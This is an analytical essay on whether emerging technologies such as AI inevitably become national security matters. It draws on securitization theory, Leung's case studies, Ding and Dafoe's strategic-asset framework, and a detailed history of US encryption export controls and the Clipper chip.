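# Do emerging technologies inevitably become national security matters, and is AI following the pattern?

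## What it means for a technology to become a security matter

Governments sometimes restrict technology on national security grounds. They have required export licences for encryption software and satellite parts, barred foreign suppliers from telephone networks and limited who may buy the machines that make advanced computer chips. Many writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become a security matter too, and some think that every strategically important technology must. Testing that expectation requires an account of what becoming a security matter involves. Political scientists have a theory of this, called securitization.

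Securitization is the process by which people come to present, accept and handle an issue as a matter of security. Ole Wæver set out an early version of the idea in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995). Most later writers start from the version in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde. Scholars call this group the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute where its members worked. Before them, most specialists treated security threats as facts about the world, usually military ones. During the 1980s, reformers wanted to add pollution, poverty and migration to the list. Wæver objected that both camps treated security as something that exists independently of how people talk about it, and as a good thing that people should want more of. He asked instead what officials do when they call something a security matter.

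Wæver's answer came from the philosophy of language. A speech act is an utterance that performs an action, as when a couple marry by saying "I do" or a dignitary names a ship by pronouncing its name. He argued that when a representative of the state calls a development a security problem, that person claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it.

### The five parts, and one example

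In the 1998 book's account, a securitizing actor, normally someone with authority, declares an existential threat to a referent object, meaning a danger to its survival. The referent object is whatever the actor says needs protection, such as a state, an economy, or a way of life. The actor asks an audience to accept extraordinary measures, which are steps that the usual rules would not allow.

The British decision to invade Iraq in 2003 is an example. Tony Blair, the prime minister, was the securitizing actor. The existential threat, in his account, was Saddam Hussein's weapons of mass destruction, and the referent object was the safety of Britain and the wider world. The extraordinary measure was war against a country that had not attacked Britain. The audience is harder to identify. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, reports the political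 scientist Paul Roe's finding that Blair obtained Parliament's formal agreement but never won the public's moral support.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) call the declaration of a security threat a securitizing move. It becomes securitization only when the relevant audience accepts it, and a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, quoted in Stritzel (2007), builds success into the term. Acceptance is hard to identify. The 1998 book requires only that the threat gain enough "resonance" for emergency measures to become possible, which Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka reasonably find vague. One researcher they discuss proposes a change in policy as the indicator, but policies change by degrees, so it can still be unclear whether an audience has accepted the threat. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka also recommend looking for the "enabling audience", whose consent empowers somebody to act. For a technology,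 that will seldom be the general public and is more likely to be a legislature, a cabinet committee or the agency that issues licences.

People's acceptance that something is a security threat does not show that the danger is real. After the invasion of Iraq, American and British inspectors searched for Iraqi stockpiles and found none. According to *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), securitizing an issue means only that somebody's portrayal of the danger has persuaded others. Real dangers can also go unsecuritized. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, points out, yet governments treat road deaths as a matter for ordinary politics and have suspended civil rights over terrorism. Some mainstream scholars complain that the Copenhagen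 School takes threats too lightly, while some critics on the other side say that climate change is dire enough to deserve securitizing. Both complaints are about what governments ought to do, so neither gives a reason to infer from a government's alarm about a technology that the technology is dangerous, or that the alarm is invented.

### Security without a speech

Technology controls are often routine, unlike the Iraq debate. An official adds an item to a list and an exporter fills in a form, without any minister claiming that survival is at stake. A second body of work, known as the Paris School, studies this kind of security.

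Bourbeau, in *Moving Forward Together* (2014), describes the two approaches as a logic of exception and a logic of routine. In the logic of exception, leaders fight existential threats with exceptional measures. Kirk and McDonald, in *The Politics of Exceptionalism* (2021), note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, national leaders' talk of being "at war" with the virus often accompanied lockdowns and wider police powers. In the logic of routine, security consists of patterned, repeated practices, which bureaucrats and security professionals typically carry out. Balzacq and colleagues (2010), writing from the Paris side, agree with Wæver that people construct security problems, but think the Copenhagen account relies too heavily on what politicians say. Jef Huysmans, in *What's in an act?*, uses the phrase "little security nothings" for what that account neglects, the devices and practices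 so banal that nobody notices a political decision in them.

Looking only for emergency decrees misses much of securitization, as several cases in the review by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka show. Didier Bigo studied police officers, border guards and intelligence officers and found that they had grouped migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking together, so that governments handled all four as security problems at the expense of other ways of seeing them. Balzacq found that linking European Union databases extended the reach of the security field and led some staff to see themselves as security professionals for the first time. Tugba Basaran traced airport waiting zones, which look like an exceptional measure, to ordinary laws.

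The concept of securitization can become too broad if it covers practices as well as speeches. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, reports Wæver's reply that a researcher who treats securitization purely as practice ends up mapping every interaction between people, and that nobody remains responsible for choosing to securitize. This concern applies to technology because states regulate many products for reasons other than security, such as safety, tax or fair trade. A reasonable compromise is to count an administrative rule as security treatment when its legal basis or stated purpose is security, whether or not anyone made a speech about it.

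### Threat logic and risk logic

Officials can treat an issue as a security matter without identifying an enemy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, adapting earlier work by Mark Rhinard and colleagues, compare threat logic and risk logic with normal politics. Under threat logic, security means defence against a named adversary, and officials who foresee direct harm claim secrecy and wide discretion in the name of survival. Under risk logic, security means the continuing management of possible harms, so officials look at the conditions that could lead to harm and respond with precautions and safety margins. In normal politics, they trade the issue off against other goods, as they would a road or a school.

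A government can adopt nearly opposite policies toward the same laboratory technique, depending on what it fears. If it fears that a rival state will use the technique to make weapons, it will try to deny that state the equipment and knowledge. If it fears an accidental release, it will inspect laboratories, including its own, and may want the rival's laboratories to be as safe as possible.

Scholars dispute whether risk logic is a form of securitization. Corry (2012) argues in *Securitisation and 'riskification'* that it is not. He defines threats as direct causes of harm and risks as conditions that make harm possible, and he treats the politics of risk as separate, with its own advantages and dangers. Wæver had earlier made a related point about the environment, arguing that security has conventionally been a contest of wills, in which one side tries to override another, and that pollution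 has no will. Mees and Surian (2023) take the opposite view in *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens*, placing threat logic and risk logic on a single scale of securitization, with threat at the stronger end.

Their Dutch case shows why the line is hard to draw. The Netherlands has long treated flooding as a matter of national security. It has a Delta Law, a Delta Commissioner and a fund of about 1.25 billion euros a year until 2032, all without an enemy and with little drama. In *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2023) compared the country with Norway and Sweden and found risk-oriented securitization described as "business as usual". Mees and Surian's broader usage is more practical for comparing technologies, provided that one always says which logic is at work. However, it also makes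 securitization easier to find in any case, which matters for the claims of inevitability discussed below.

### Larger than a state, and back to ordinary politics

The referent object, the thing to be protected, is usually a state. In macrosecuritization, it is something larger, usually humanity as a whole. Buzan and Wæver introduced the idea in 2009 for cases where many smaller security concerns are organised around one global danger. Climate change is an obvious candidate. National and global framings can coexist, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells stress that competition between states can undermine the coordination needed to address a common danger. Attempts at macrosecuritization may also fail.

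Desecuritization is the return of an issue to ordinary politics, regulation or commerce. Wæver thought it generally the better aim, and called for "less security, more politics". His main example was détente, the easing of tension between the Cold War blocs in Europe. Eastern governments could suppress almost any contact with the West by treating it as a threat to their survival. Western politicians, above all Willy Brandt in West Germany, tried to remove some of the threats that gave those governments their excuse. East and West then bargained over human rights and exchanges between their societies, and so, in effect, over the limits of what counted as a security matter. With technology, desecuritization is usually more routine, as when an item comes off a control list or a licence requirement lapses.

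### Signs that an observer can check

Mees and Surian measured securitization without guessing what an audience believed. They read 19 Dutch policy documents and interviewed seven officials and experts, looking for three kinds of evidence. The first was wording. Words such as "survival", "emergency" and "immediately" pointed to threat logic, while "probability", "resilience" and "precaution" pointed to risk logic. The second was whether the documents put soldiers and police or risk managers and insurers in charge, and the third was which tools those actors received.

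A similar approach works for technologies. The signs below are ordered from least to most by how far the state replaces the people who would otherwise make the decisions.

| Sign | What to look for | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Official security language | Strategies, speeches and reports that present the technology as a threat, or as something the nation must protect | Officials may say it and then do nothing |
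| Licensing, investment screening and supplier bans | Export controls, which are legal requirements to obtain a government licence before sending goods, software or knowledge abroad; government review of foreign purchases of companies; the exclusion of particular suppliers | The motive may be to shelter domestic firms; most trade may continue as before |
| Secrecy, compulsion or state control of development | Classified research, orders that companies must obey, government direction or ownership of the work | It may cover one military use and leave the civilian technology alone |

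This ordering is only a reading aid. No theory described above predicts that governments move through the rows in order. A military laboratory may classify its research before any politician has heard of it, and if the Paris School is right, licensing can come well before the speeches. A government can also do all of these things at once, to different parts of one technology.

Language is the weakest evidence that a technology has become a security matter. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts about AI, applying the code "security" 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times. These totals show that security was a frequent topic, but not whether anyone needed a licence.

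### Three claims inside the word "inevitable"

People who call the securitization of technology inevitable may mean any of three things, and the evidence that would refute each is different.

The weak claim is that strategic technologies always receive some security treatment. A technology of great economic and military value that the major states left alone for decades would refute it. Such a case will be very hard to find if a paragraph in a defence strategy counts as treatment, because defence strategies mention nearly everything, and harder still if any form of risk management counts. The claim is interesting only if treatment requires licensing, screening or bans. Calling a technology strategic only after governments restrict it would also make a counterexample impossible.

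The strong claim is that emerging technologies always come to be treated mainly as security matters. A technology's presence on a control list does not establish this, since a state can restrict a few exports of a product and otherwise leave it to the market. The test is whether security or commerce prevails when the two conflict. The strong claim gains support if officials keep controls in place despite heavy and visible costs to their own industry. It fails if a technology stays under some security controls for years while companies, customers and civilian regulators decide most of what gets built, sold and used.

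The irreversible claim is that security treatment never recedes. A government refutes it by lifting its controls and leaving them off while the technology is still militarily useful. Freeing exports of an obsolete machine proves very little. If a ministry drops a licence requirement but an intelligence agency secures the same result by quieter means, security treatment has only changed form. Partial retreats are harder to judge. A state that frees sales to most countries but still bars them to a few has refuted the claim as stated, but not the weaker claim that some core of control survives.

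The strong claim entails the weak one. The irreversible claim is independent of both, since light controls could last forever and dominant ones could be temporary.

One good counterexample refutes the claim that emerging technologies always become security matters, but it does little against the claim that they usually do, which may be all that the more careful proponents mean. Testing the weaker claim requires a count across fairly chosen cases. Research on securitization is a poor source for that count because, as Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka acknowledge, it has concentrated on attempts that succeeded. Securitization theory does not show that the outcome is inevitable either. Vuori accepts that securitization has regular triggers, but holds that they "are not deterministic" and that leaders can perceive a threat without securitizing it, or act against one without securitizing it first.

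## Theories that predict a common pattern, and the problem of which cases are chosen

Anyone counting how often technologies become security matters needs a definition of which technologies qualify and a rule for choosing among them. Leung (2019) supplied both in her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* She compared aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States and argued that all three followed "a distinct pattern of politics". She then used the pattern to forecast the politics of AI, including a turn to export controls.

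### Leung's model

Leung studies what she calls strategic general purpose technologies. A general purpose technology has a very wide range of uses, like electricity or the computer. It is strategic if it could also produce vast economic value and substantially affect national security, either by strengthening armed forces or by creating risks of harm. Those risks can come from misuse, accidents or slower changes such as a loss of stability between rival states.

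Three actors compete over such a technology. The state wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from the technology's risks. Firms want profit. Researchers, whom Leung defines as people in universities and non-profit institutions, want to pursue their research. She assumes that these goals stay fixed while how each actor pursues them changes over three phases.

- **Emergence.** Governments pay for most early research, because the returns are too uncertain for private investors. Universities and government laboratories do the work.
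- **Commercialisation.** Firms find products to sell, and private money replaces public money. Other countries acquire the technology, armed forces take an interest, and people begin to worry about misuse.
- **Consolidation.** A few firms dominate the market, and their disputes with the state intensify. An accident or a case of misuse often starts this phase by frightening the public.

By the last phase, the state depends on firms for the best technology and worries more about where they sell it, because the foreign customers who bring in revenue may be the state's adversaries. The state no longer leads in funding or skill, but it still makes the law, so Leung expects it to legislate more as the technology matures.

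She derived seven trends from this model and checked each against the three histories.

| Predicted trend | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| State depends more on firms' technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State tries harder to stop firms spreading the technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firms face more public backlash for selling to the state | Did not arise | Did not arise | Yes |
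| State support matters less to research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State tries harder to stop researchers spreading knowledge and talent | Did not arise | Yes | Yes |
| Firms' support matters more to research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers clash more with firms over ethics | Did not arise | Yes | Did not arise |

The predictions hold in 16 of 21 instances. Those about state restrictions hold in five of six, and those about protest in only two of six.

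A "yes" in the rows on restriction means that the conflict grew, but doesn't indicate who won. In cryptography, Leung concludes that firms appear to have beaten the state on export controls. Her results therefore support the weak claim that strategic technologies always receive some security treatment, but they do not show that security became the dominant consideration or that controls stayed in place.

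Coding the cases also involves judgement. Leung's summary records legal constraints on aerospace as constant, because aviation law already existed, but her text describes Congress tightening the rules on satellite exports.

### Her three explanations for the exceptions

Leung explains most of the exceptions by three features of the technology's setting. One is whether the technology began in defence or in civilian life. Aerospace grew out of the space race, and the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, developed cryptography in secret. In both cases the government cared about security from the start. Biotechnology began in publicly funded civilian research, so the government focused first on economic growth and much later on security. Leung suggests that governments may also be quicker to restrict technologies that began in defence, but says her cases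 cannot test this.

Another feature is whether the state is the industry's main customer. Aerospace firms, including newer ones such as SpaceX, relied on government contracts, which gave the state more power over them. This reliance also explains why the state had no growing conflict with aerospace researchers, most of whom already worked for the government or its contractors.

The last factor is how exposed firms are to public opinion. Apple and Google sell to consumers, and both resisted government requests for access to user data. Less visible service providers cooperated with the NSA. Biotechnology firms doing biodefence work drew little criticism, partly because few people had heard of them.

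These explanations are plausible, but Leung arrived at them after seeing where the model failed. With only three cases, three factors could explain almost any set of exceptions. The explanations need to be tested on technologies she did not use to devise them.

### When a technology deserves to be called strategic

Leung takes a technology's importance to security as a starting point. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, ask what should lead a government to call a technology or material strategic. They argue that military usefulness is not enough. Machine guns are essential to infantry, but they don't need attention from the highest levels of government because most countries can easily make or buy them.

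Their theory relies on externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than those who make a decision. They express it as a formula:

**Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization**

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Externality is how far firms or individual military branches will neglect the wider national interest if left to themselves. Nationalization is the degree to which the costs or benefits they neglect fall on one nation and not on its rivals; the term does not refer to state ownership here.

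Because the terms are multiplied, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Wheat is important but not strategic, because an open market supplies it. The ozone layer is important and private actors will not protect it adequately, but it is not strategic because its loss would harm rival countries alike. Computer chips score above zero on all three terms.

Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality, which they call strategic logics:

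- **Cumulative.** Early leads are hard to overtake, because experience and scale keep newcomers out. Aircraft engines are an example.
- **Infrastructure.** The benefits spread across the economy or the armed forces, and whoever pays for the investment cannot collect them all. Railways did this in the nineteenth century.
- **Dependency.** There are few suppliers and few substitutes, so an adversary could cut off supply.

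Germany's need for nitrates in the First World War shows how the formula works. Their importance was high because the army needed them for explosives. The externality arose because Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's supply, and an individual German importer had little reason to allow for the danger that the whole army might run short. The nationalization term was also high, because a British naval blockade could stop shipments to Germany without stopping Britain's own. German firms then expanded production of synthetic nitrogen compounds, using a process that chemists had developed before the war. The army needed explosives as much as before, but it depended less on Chile, so the strategic level of imported nitrates fell.

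Ding and Dafoe say that an asset's strategic level depends on circumstances rather than on the good itself. The level can therefore fall while the asset remains useful. Such a fall would give governments a reason to relax controls, which counts against the claim that the process is irreversible, but they may not act on it.

Governments have often ignored the distinctions that Ding and Dafoe recommend. In 1986 the United States treated the whole machine tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on exports from Japan and other countries, though many of the tools were standard models that several countries made. The limits also held back new producers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, who were reducing American dependence on Japan. Meanwhile, defence planners overlooked a real dependency until 1988, when a clothing company called Avtex announced that it was closing. Avtex was the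 only producer of a rayon fibre that American missiles and rockets needed.

Even if every important technology became strategic in Ding and Dafoe's sense, governments would not have to respond with licensing or bans. They might instead promote sales abroad to build a cumulative advantage, fund research and set common standards for an infrastructure technology, or find new suppliers to reduce a dependency. Export controls can be counterproductive, because domestic firms lose foreign revenue that helps them stay ahead.

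### What three cases can support

Leung chose her cases from seven candidates, which she scored on the three parts of her definition.

| Candidate | Chosen? | Range of uses | Security relevance | Economic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Yes | High | High | High |
| Biotechnology | Yes | High | High | High |
| Aerospace | Yes | Moderate | High | High |
| Nuclear technology | No | Low | High | High |
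| Microprocessors | No | High | Low | High |
| Lasers | No | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Nanotechnology | No | High | Unclear | Unclear |

She chose the three with the highest overall scores. Microprocessors would have ranked above aerospace on economic value and generality alone, but the security scores kept them out of the top three.

This was reasonable for her purpose, which was to find precedents for AI. But her cases cannot show that all emerging technologies become security matters, because she chose only technologies that already were. She writes that a technology's security relevance "guarantees the involvement of the state", but a state can be involved without restricting anyone, so her findings are still informative. They support the conditional claim that once a technology matters to security, the US government tends to try harder to control its spread.

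Even the conditional claim has a problem, because security relevance is hard to judge before a government has reacted. Leung rated it low for microprocessors in 2019, but two years later Ding and Dafoe listed chips as strategic under all three of their logics. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that by 2023 the US Commerce Department was controlling exports of the hardware needed to train the most advanced AI models. Including microprocessors might well have strengthened Leung's pattern. But if researchers judge a technology's security relevance partly by how governments treat it, they learn little from finding that governments treat security-relevant technologies as security matters.

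Three cases would be a small sample even if Leung had drawn them at random. Suppose that every technology has the same probability, *p*, of facing growing restrictions on its spread, and that the cases are independent. The chance of finding such restrictions in all three is then *p*³. The lowest value of *p* that is compatible with this result, at the usual 5 per cent level, comes from setting *p*³ equal to 0.05:

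*p* = 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.37

Three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as about 37 per cent. If the rate were one half, three successes would still occur one time in eight. For restrictions on researchers, which grew in two cases out of three, the same method gives a lower bound of about 14 per cent. It would take 29 successes in a row to show that the true rate is at least 90 per cent.

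Leung's three cases are also not independent. They all come from one country, and many of the same officials, laws and adversaries appear in more than one. She begins the last phase of both aerospace and biotechnology, and a new stage of cryptography, in 2001. The terrorist attacks of that September, and the anthrax letters that followed, changed American security policy in general. If they led the government to tighten controls on several technologies at once, the three cases provide less evidence than three independent cases would. The overlap is only partial, since Leung attributes the satellite restrictions mainly to fear of China.

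The cases were also not chosen at random, which is a more serious problem. The 37 per cent figure holds only for a random sample, but Leung's rule favoured technologies that governments were likely to restrict, so the true rate among all emerging technologies could be lower still. The cases also helped to shape the model they were testing. Leung says that she built it from earlier research and "general intuition", then refined it in response to the histories.

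A fairer test would start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as the US Defense Department's 1990 list of twenty critical technologies, which Ding and Dafoe discuss. A researcher could count how many of the twenty came under new licensing rules, investment screening or bans, and how many were later freed from them. Because the department chose the technologies for their importance to weapons, this would still test only the conditional claim, but the sample would include failures as well as successes.

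### The commercial internet

Vermeer, writing for the American research organisation RAND, instead chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways. His sample is not random either, but it includes a technology of enormous economic and military value from which the US government deliberately stepped back.

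The Defense Department's research agency paid for the early work on the internet, and the government was an important first customer. By the 1980s a civilian agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF), was running the main long-distance network, or backbone, which connected regional research networks. Its rules limited commercial traffic, but NSF told the regional networks to look for commercial customers and encouraged companies to build their own long-distance networks. The backbone closed on 30 April 1995, according to an NSF press release (1995). By NSF's account, its direct role in the internet ended in 1998, and a non-profit body took over supervising domain names.

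The Federal Communications Commission also did not regulate internet services at the time. In the Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone*, someone who wrote a study for the commission recalls that companies had no regulatory obligation to connect their networks to one another. NSF had laid the foundation for that policy.

In July 1997 the Clinton White House made this approach official in its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce. The framework states that "the private sector must continue to lead" and that the internet should not operate as a regulated industry. Clinton ordered every federal department and agency to follow its principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). He also wanted other governments to keep the internet a "global free-trade zone" (RFE/RL, 1997).

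Leung's suggestion that governments restrict defence-born technologies more readily does not fit this case. The strong claim, that security always becomes the main consideration, fits it even less well, because Vermeer describes a conflict between security and commerce that the government lost. The US government asked the Internet Engineering Task Force, a private body that writes technical standards, to change the internet's protocols so that officials could lawfully access communications. The task force refused, arguing among other things that the change would harm network security and impose large costs on developers.

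The weak claim still holds, because during the same years the government classed encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. It did this while promoting internet commerce, even though online shopping and banking depended on encryption to be safe.

Whether security control of the internet was avoided or only delayed depends partly on how long one is willing to wait. Leung expects the state to step back during commercialisation, so a lightly regulated internet in 1997 does not contradict her. She also sets no timetable, which makes her prediction hard to refute. By her dates, cryptography took 21 years to reach the phase of open conflict, aerospace 44 and biotechnology 48. Counted from 1974, when the internet's core protocols were published, the same intervals would put the conflict anywhere between 1995 and 2022.

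That period is now over, and the outcome is mixed. Governments have barred certain foreign suppliers from communications networks on security grounds, and authoritarian states censor what their citizens can read online. Yet in 2024 Vermeer still described the internet's technical standards as the work of open, largely private bodies. Security control came late to some of the equipment and has mostly not reached the shared protocols. This is good evidence against the strong claim, but the United States opened the internet to commerce soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, when American firms led the industry and no rival was close. It might have been less relaxed about a technology in which a hostile power was catching up.

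### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, is a weaker counterexample. The United States launched a national initiative in 2000, and the government has since treated the field mostly as a matter of research funding and product safety. Rules that protect people's health from tiny particles in consumer goods are a form of risk management, but they do not count as security treatment here because their purpose is not national security.

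Leung scored nanotechnology high for generality but "unclear" for both economic value and security relevance, and therefore left it out. A forecaster in 2000 would have had good reason to list it as a future strategic technology, since the government had just made it a national priority. By 2019 its value was still uncertain, and it dropped off the list. Histories of strategic technologies have this problem in general, because technologies that disappoint tend to disappear from the sample, and they are also the ones that governments have least reason to restrict.

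It is too early to say that nanotechnology will not become a security matter. If it follows the intervals in Leung's cases, conflict between firms and the state would come between 2021 and 2048, and her rating of microprocessors shows how quickly a judgement about security relevance can go out of date. Nanotechnology may also be too unimportant to have drawn state control. In Ding and Dafoe's formula, a technology of low importance has a low strategic level whatever its externalities, so a government loses very little by leaving it alone. So far, nanotechnology counts against the claim that every emerging technology becomes a security matter, but not against the narrower claim that those that turn out to be powerful do.

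## Encryption: controlling knowledge, and why the controls were given up

Encryption is the clearest case of a government giving up security controls on a technology still useful to soldiers and spies. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the right secret number, called a key, can read it. Until the 1970s, most American expertise in encryption was at the NSA, the government's eavesdropping agency. The agency spent the next quarter century trying to slow the spread of strong encryption, mainly through export licensing. In January 2000 the government abandoned most of that licensing.

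Encryption was hard for the NSA to control because it is largely knowledge. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council committee of 16 experts pointed out that a person can carry an encryption method abroad in their head, whereas a missile part has to be shipped. Software is nearly as hard to stop, since one smuggled copy can be duplicated any number of times.

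### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public key cryptography. Earlier methods required two people to agree on a secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages. In the new method, each person publishes one key, which anybody, even a stranger, can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon produced a working version, called RSA.

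None of the five worked for the NSA, so it could not use an employment contract or security clearance to silence them. Leung describes the other methods it tried. It told NSF, which funded much of the research, that federal law gave the NSA sole control of cryptography. When an NSF official challenged this, the NSA backed down and settled for reviewing grant proposals. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the organisers of an engineering conference that its papers might break arms export law, but several universities supported their speakers and the conference went ahead. In 1978 the NSA used the Invention Secrecy Act, which allows the government to classify a patent application, to impose secrecy orders on George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and Carl Nicolai, a freelance inventor. It withdrew both orders after public protests.

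Voluntary review lasted longer. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education set up a study group, which proposed that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. The scheme began in 1980 and was still running in 1996, when the National Research Council reported that the NSA had asked for few changes and that academic research had apparently suffered no lasting harm. Vermeer counts this as a success, because academics had come to accept that the government had a legitimate interest. That seems fair, but the NSA was not controlling very much if it seldom asked for changes. When it did press Xerox to suppress a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the company's researchers, Xerox complied. Someone who had reviewed the paper then leaked it onto the internet, and the agency dropped its request.

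### Export licences and the 40-bit key

Export law gave the government more control, because companies have more to lose than professors. Encryption counted as a munition, so exporters needed the State Department's approval. The department could take as long as it liked, and no court could review its decisions. The Commerce Department ran a separate list for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its officials had 120 days to decide, and the law required them to consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers could get something equivalent elsewhere.

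According to the National Research Council, the controls had two purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, since senior intelligence officials accepted that they could not prevent it forever. The other was to make companies show their products to the government, which could then influence the designs.

From 1992, ordinary commercial software could move to the Commerce list if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Banks could obtain much stronger products. The committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and suspected it was a political compromise.

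A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys:

- 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion
- 2⁵⁶ ≈ 72,000 trillion, or 65,536 times as many

Fifty-six bits was the key length of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had adopted for its own unclassified data in 1977. IBM's original design had used 128 bits, and the NSA's part in shortening the key made many people suspect it wanted a cipher it could break. But some of the NSA's other changes seem to have made DES stronger.

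An attacker who knows no shortcut must try keys one at a time, and on average will find the right one after trying half of them. Several people did this publicly during the 1990s.

| Date | Key length | Who found the key | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | Damien Doligez in France, with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | An MIT student, with one $83,000 graphics computer | 8 days |
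| June 1997 | 56 bits | Volunteers who linked thousands of computers over the internet | About 3 months |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, with a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 | 56 hours |

The student's computer tested about 830,000 keys a second, so it would need 15 days to try every 40-bit key and about 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key. The foundation's machine tested roughly 90 billion keys a second and could try every 56-bit key in nine days, though by luck it found the right one in under three. Since a civil liberties group could break 56-bit encryption this way, a foreign intelligence service could too.

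American law did not limit the encryption people could use within the United States, but the export rules weakened it anyway. Netscape sold a web browser with strong encryption in American shops and offered a weaker, 40-bit version online, where foreigners could download it. Most Americans chose the download because it was easier. Other companies made only a weak version, because they earned about half their revenue abroad and marketing and supporting two versions cost far more than writing them.

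### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that would encrypt calls with DES. The NSA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) feared that a mass market in such phones would defeat wiretaps. In April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative called the Clipper chip. It used a classified NSA algorithm that was much stronger than DES, but the government would keep a copy of every chip's key, split between two agencies, an arrangement known as key escrow. During a call, the chip would transmit data identifying itself and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves of the chip's key, use them to decrypt the call's key, and listen.

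The scheme was voluntary, and the government offered to relax export controls on products that used it. Of 320 public comments, all but two were hostile. Companies doubted that foreign customers would buy a telephone whose keys the American government held, and civil liberties groups expected the scheme to become compulsory. The government adopted the standard anyway in February 1994. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that only a 16-bit checksum protected the identifying data. A user could therefore try forgeries until the chip accepted one, and then use the strong encryption without giving investigators a usable key. The Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 Clipper devices to start the market, and fewer than 8,000 others were sold.

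In 1996 the Clinton administration tried again with a software scheme in which private companies would hold the keys. It again offered easier exports in return. Tech Monitor reported that the National Research Council's committee had just advised against promoting key escrow aggressively, though the committee supported some pilot projects. Few companies adopted this scheme either.

### How the export controls ended

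By then the export controls faced several challenges. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a freelance programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that put public key encryption on ordinary computers. It soon spread abroad, and programmers in several countries helped improve it. In 1993 federal investigators began examining whether Zimmermann had broken export law, but they dropped the case in 1996.

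Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the law itself. He noticed that the rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which condense data into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. He thought the distinction absurd and wrote a program called Snuffle to show how easily a hash function could be turned into an encryption system. The State Department told him he needed an arms licence to publish it, and in 1995 he sued.

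In May 1999 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled for him by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority held that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas. It therefore considered the requirement for a licence before publication a prior restraint on speech, and found it unconstitutional because officials had unlimited discretion and applicants had no recourse to a court. The judges expressed no opinion on object code, the form that a computer runs and that most companies sell.

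Bernstein's victory never became binding precedent, although many accounts end with it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court withdrew the opinion later in 1999 when it agreed to rehear the case. The government then changed its rules, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back to the trial judge. In 2003 she ruled for the government, finding that Bernstein lacked standing to challenge the new rules.

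Business pressure grew throughout this period. Companies complained of losing hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and some supplied strong encryption through foreign subsidiaries to avoid the rules. Their best evidence was a survey by Trusted Information Systems, a security company, which had found 1,181 encryption products around the world by March 1996. Foreign products were available, but the survey exaggerated their availability. The company had examined physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products and relied on brochures for the rest. When the National Research Council read some of the foreign brochures, it found basic mistakes, including a British product that accepted a key one character long. The council doubted, however, that American security products were any better on average. A government study found no foreign maker of general-purpose software with encryption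 built in.

This last finding explains why the controls had some effect. Determined users could get strong encryption anywhere, and major powers designed their own. But most people would use encryption only if it came inside a browser or word processor, and American companies dominated that market. By restricting a few firms, the government could influence what millions of people abroad used. The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption, but added that people in the United States, where no limits applied, did not use it much either.

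The National Research Council's committee wanted the United States to promote encryption at home. It recommended that export controls be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated", with 56-bit DES easily exportable. Under its proposal, buyers abroad could have stronger products if they promised access to decrypted data when the law required it.

In December 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's jurisdiction to the Commerce Department's. The new rules kept much of the old treatment, although replacing the arms licensing office with a trade ministry looked like desecuritization. The Ninth Circuit noted that Commerce exempted other software from control if foreign suppliers already offered it, but not encryption software. Applicants still could not appeal to a court. People could export encryption source code in a printed book but not on a floppy disk,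 so in 1997 volunteers took PGP's source code abroad in books and scanned the pages.

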